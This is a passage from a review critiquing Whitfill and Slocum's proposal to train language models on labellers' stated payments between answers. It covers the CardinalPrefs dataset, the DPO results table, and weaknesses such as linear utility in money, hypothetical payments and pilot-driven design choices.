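Suppes and Winet also suggested asking people what they would pay to exchange one option for another. Baccelli and Mongin name two assumptions behind this. People must rank sums of money in the same way whichever option they hold, and some sum must exactly make up for any difference between options. Whitfill and Slocum add that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is worth exactly five improvements worth $1. A payment then equals a difference in utility,

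payment = r(x, y′) − r(x, y),

in a unit that is the same for every prompt. Payments therefore avoid their impossibility theorem for ordinal data. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough payments, training always finds the best available model.

Linearity in money is most doubtful for large sums. A person who would pay $1 to correct a typo may be unable to pay $1,000 for sound medical advice, even if the advice matters a thousand times as much to them. Money is also worth less to a rich rater than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by the standard deviation of that rater's payments, which assumes that strength of preference varies by the same amount within every rater.

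The CardinalPrefs dataset contains over 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Five hired labellers, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers with labelling experience, entered the most they would pay to get the better answer in each pair instead of the worse one. They informally reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than only picking the better answer. One randomly chosen pair with a high payment (6.34) had a full answer about data structures and a spreadsheet error message. A pair with a low payment (0.13) had two accurate answers, one of them more formal and informative.

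The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments did not differ greatly, but few people have experience of buying a better answer to a stranger's question. Labellers sometimes valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money, and the dataset pools both kinds of figure. Only one person labelled each pair used for training. Several people labelled a small separate set, and they agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

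### Evidence from stated payments

Whitfill and Slocum adapted DPO so that the score gap between two answers matches the stated payment. On pairs kept out of training, the gaps had a 55.92 per cent lower squared error than those from ordinary DPO. This shows that a model can predict the payments from the text, so they aren't pure noise. But the test compares a model trained on payments with one trained without them, and it measures error against the payments themselves. If labellers overpaid for a friendly tone, a model that learned to do the same would have a lower error.

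They also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because the distribution of payments is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. But the model's logistic curve describes the noise in repeated choices between two given answers. The spread of payments across thousands of pairs depends on which pairs the dataset contains. A dataset of close pairs would have payments clustered near zero even if every choice frequency followed the model exactly. Testing the model's assumption about noise requires repeated choices from the same pair.

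The training experiments give more direct evidence, but its quality is uneven. In one experiment, a reward model supplied the preferences, and training on the exact differences in reward between outputs led to 50 per cent higher average reward than training on choices. This shows that accurate cardinal data would help, but not whether people can supply them.

In another experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained models on the real payments. The table shows how often the trained models scored the preferred answer higher, for three strengths β of the penalty for diverging from the original model. In the last two columns, pairs with larger payments have more weight.

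| β | Trained on choices | Trained on payments | Trained on choices, weighted | Trained on payments, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Training on payments helps most on the pairs with large payments, as intended. But in the main comparison, at β = 0.1, the results are close to guessing, and at β = 0.25 both methods do worse than guessing, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. At β = 0.1, training on payments did better when the preferred answer was better in substance (47.2 against 44.8 per cent) and worse when it was better in style (55.6 against 66.7 per cent). On Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, the model trained on payments won 5.9 per cent of the time, against 3.8 per cent for the other method. Results on three tests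 of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

The best test of whether payments measure strength of preference compared them with labellers' choices between whole models. Labellers picked the better answer to each of three prompts and stated their payments, then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. Training on payments favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, and training on choices between answers did so in 83.3 per cent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments led to the right model 91.7 per cent of the time and choices between answers 33.3 per cent, with both counted as right if the labeller had no preference.

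Here the payments predicted a further choice, between the models, which frequencies near 100 per cent could not have done. But Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results, and choosing a design this way tends to exaggerate the effect. The labellers had also just stated their payments, and may have added them up to decide between the models. A stronger test would fix the design in advance and ask labellers for their payments and their choice of model on different days.
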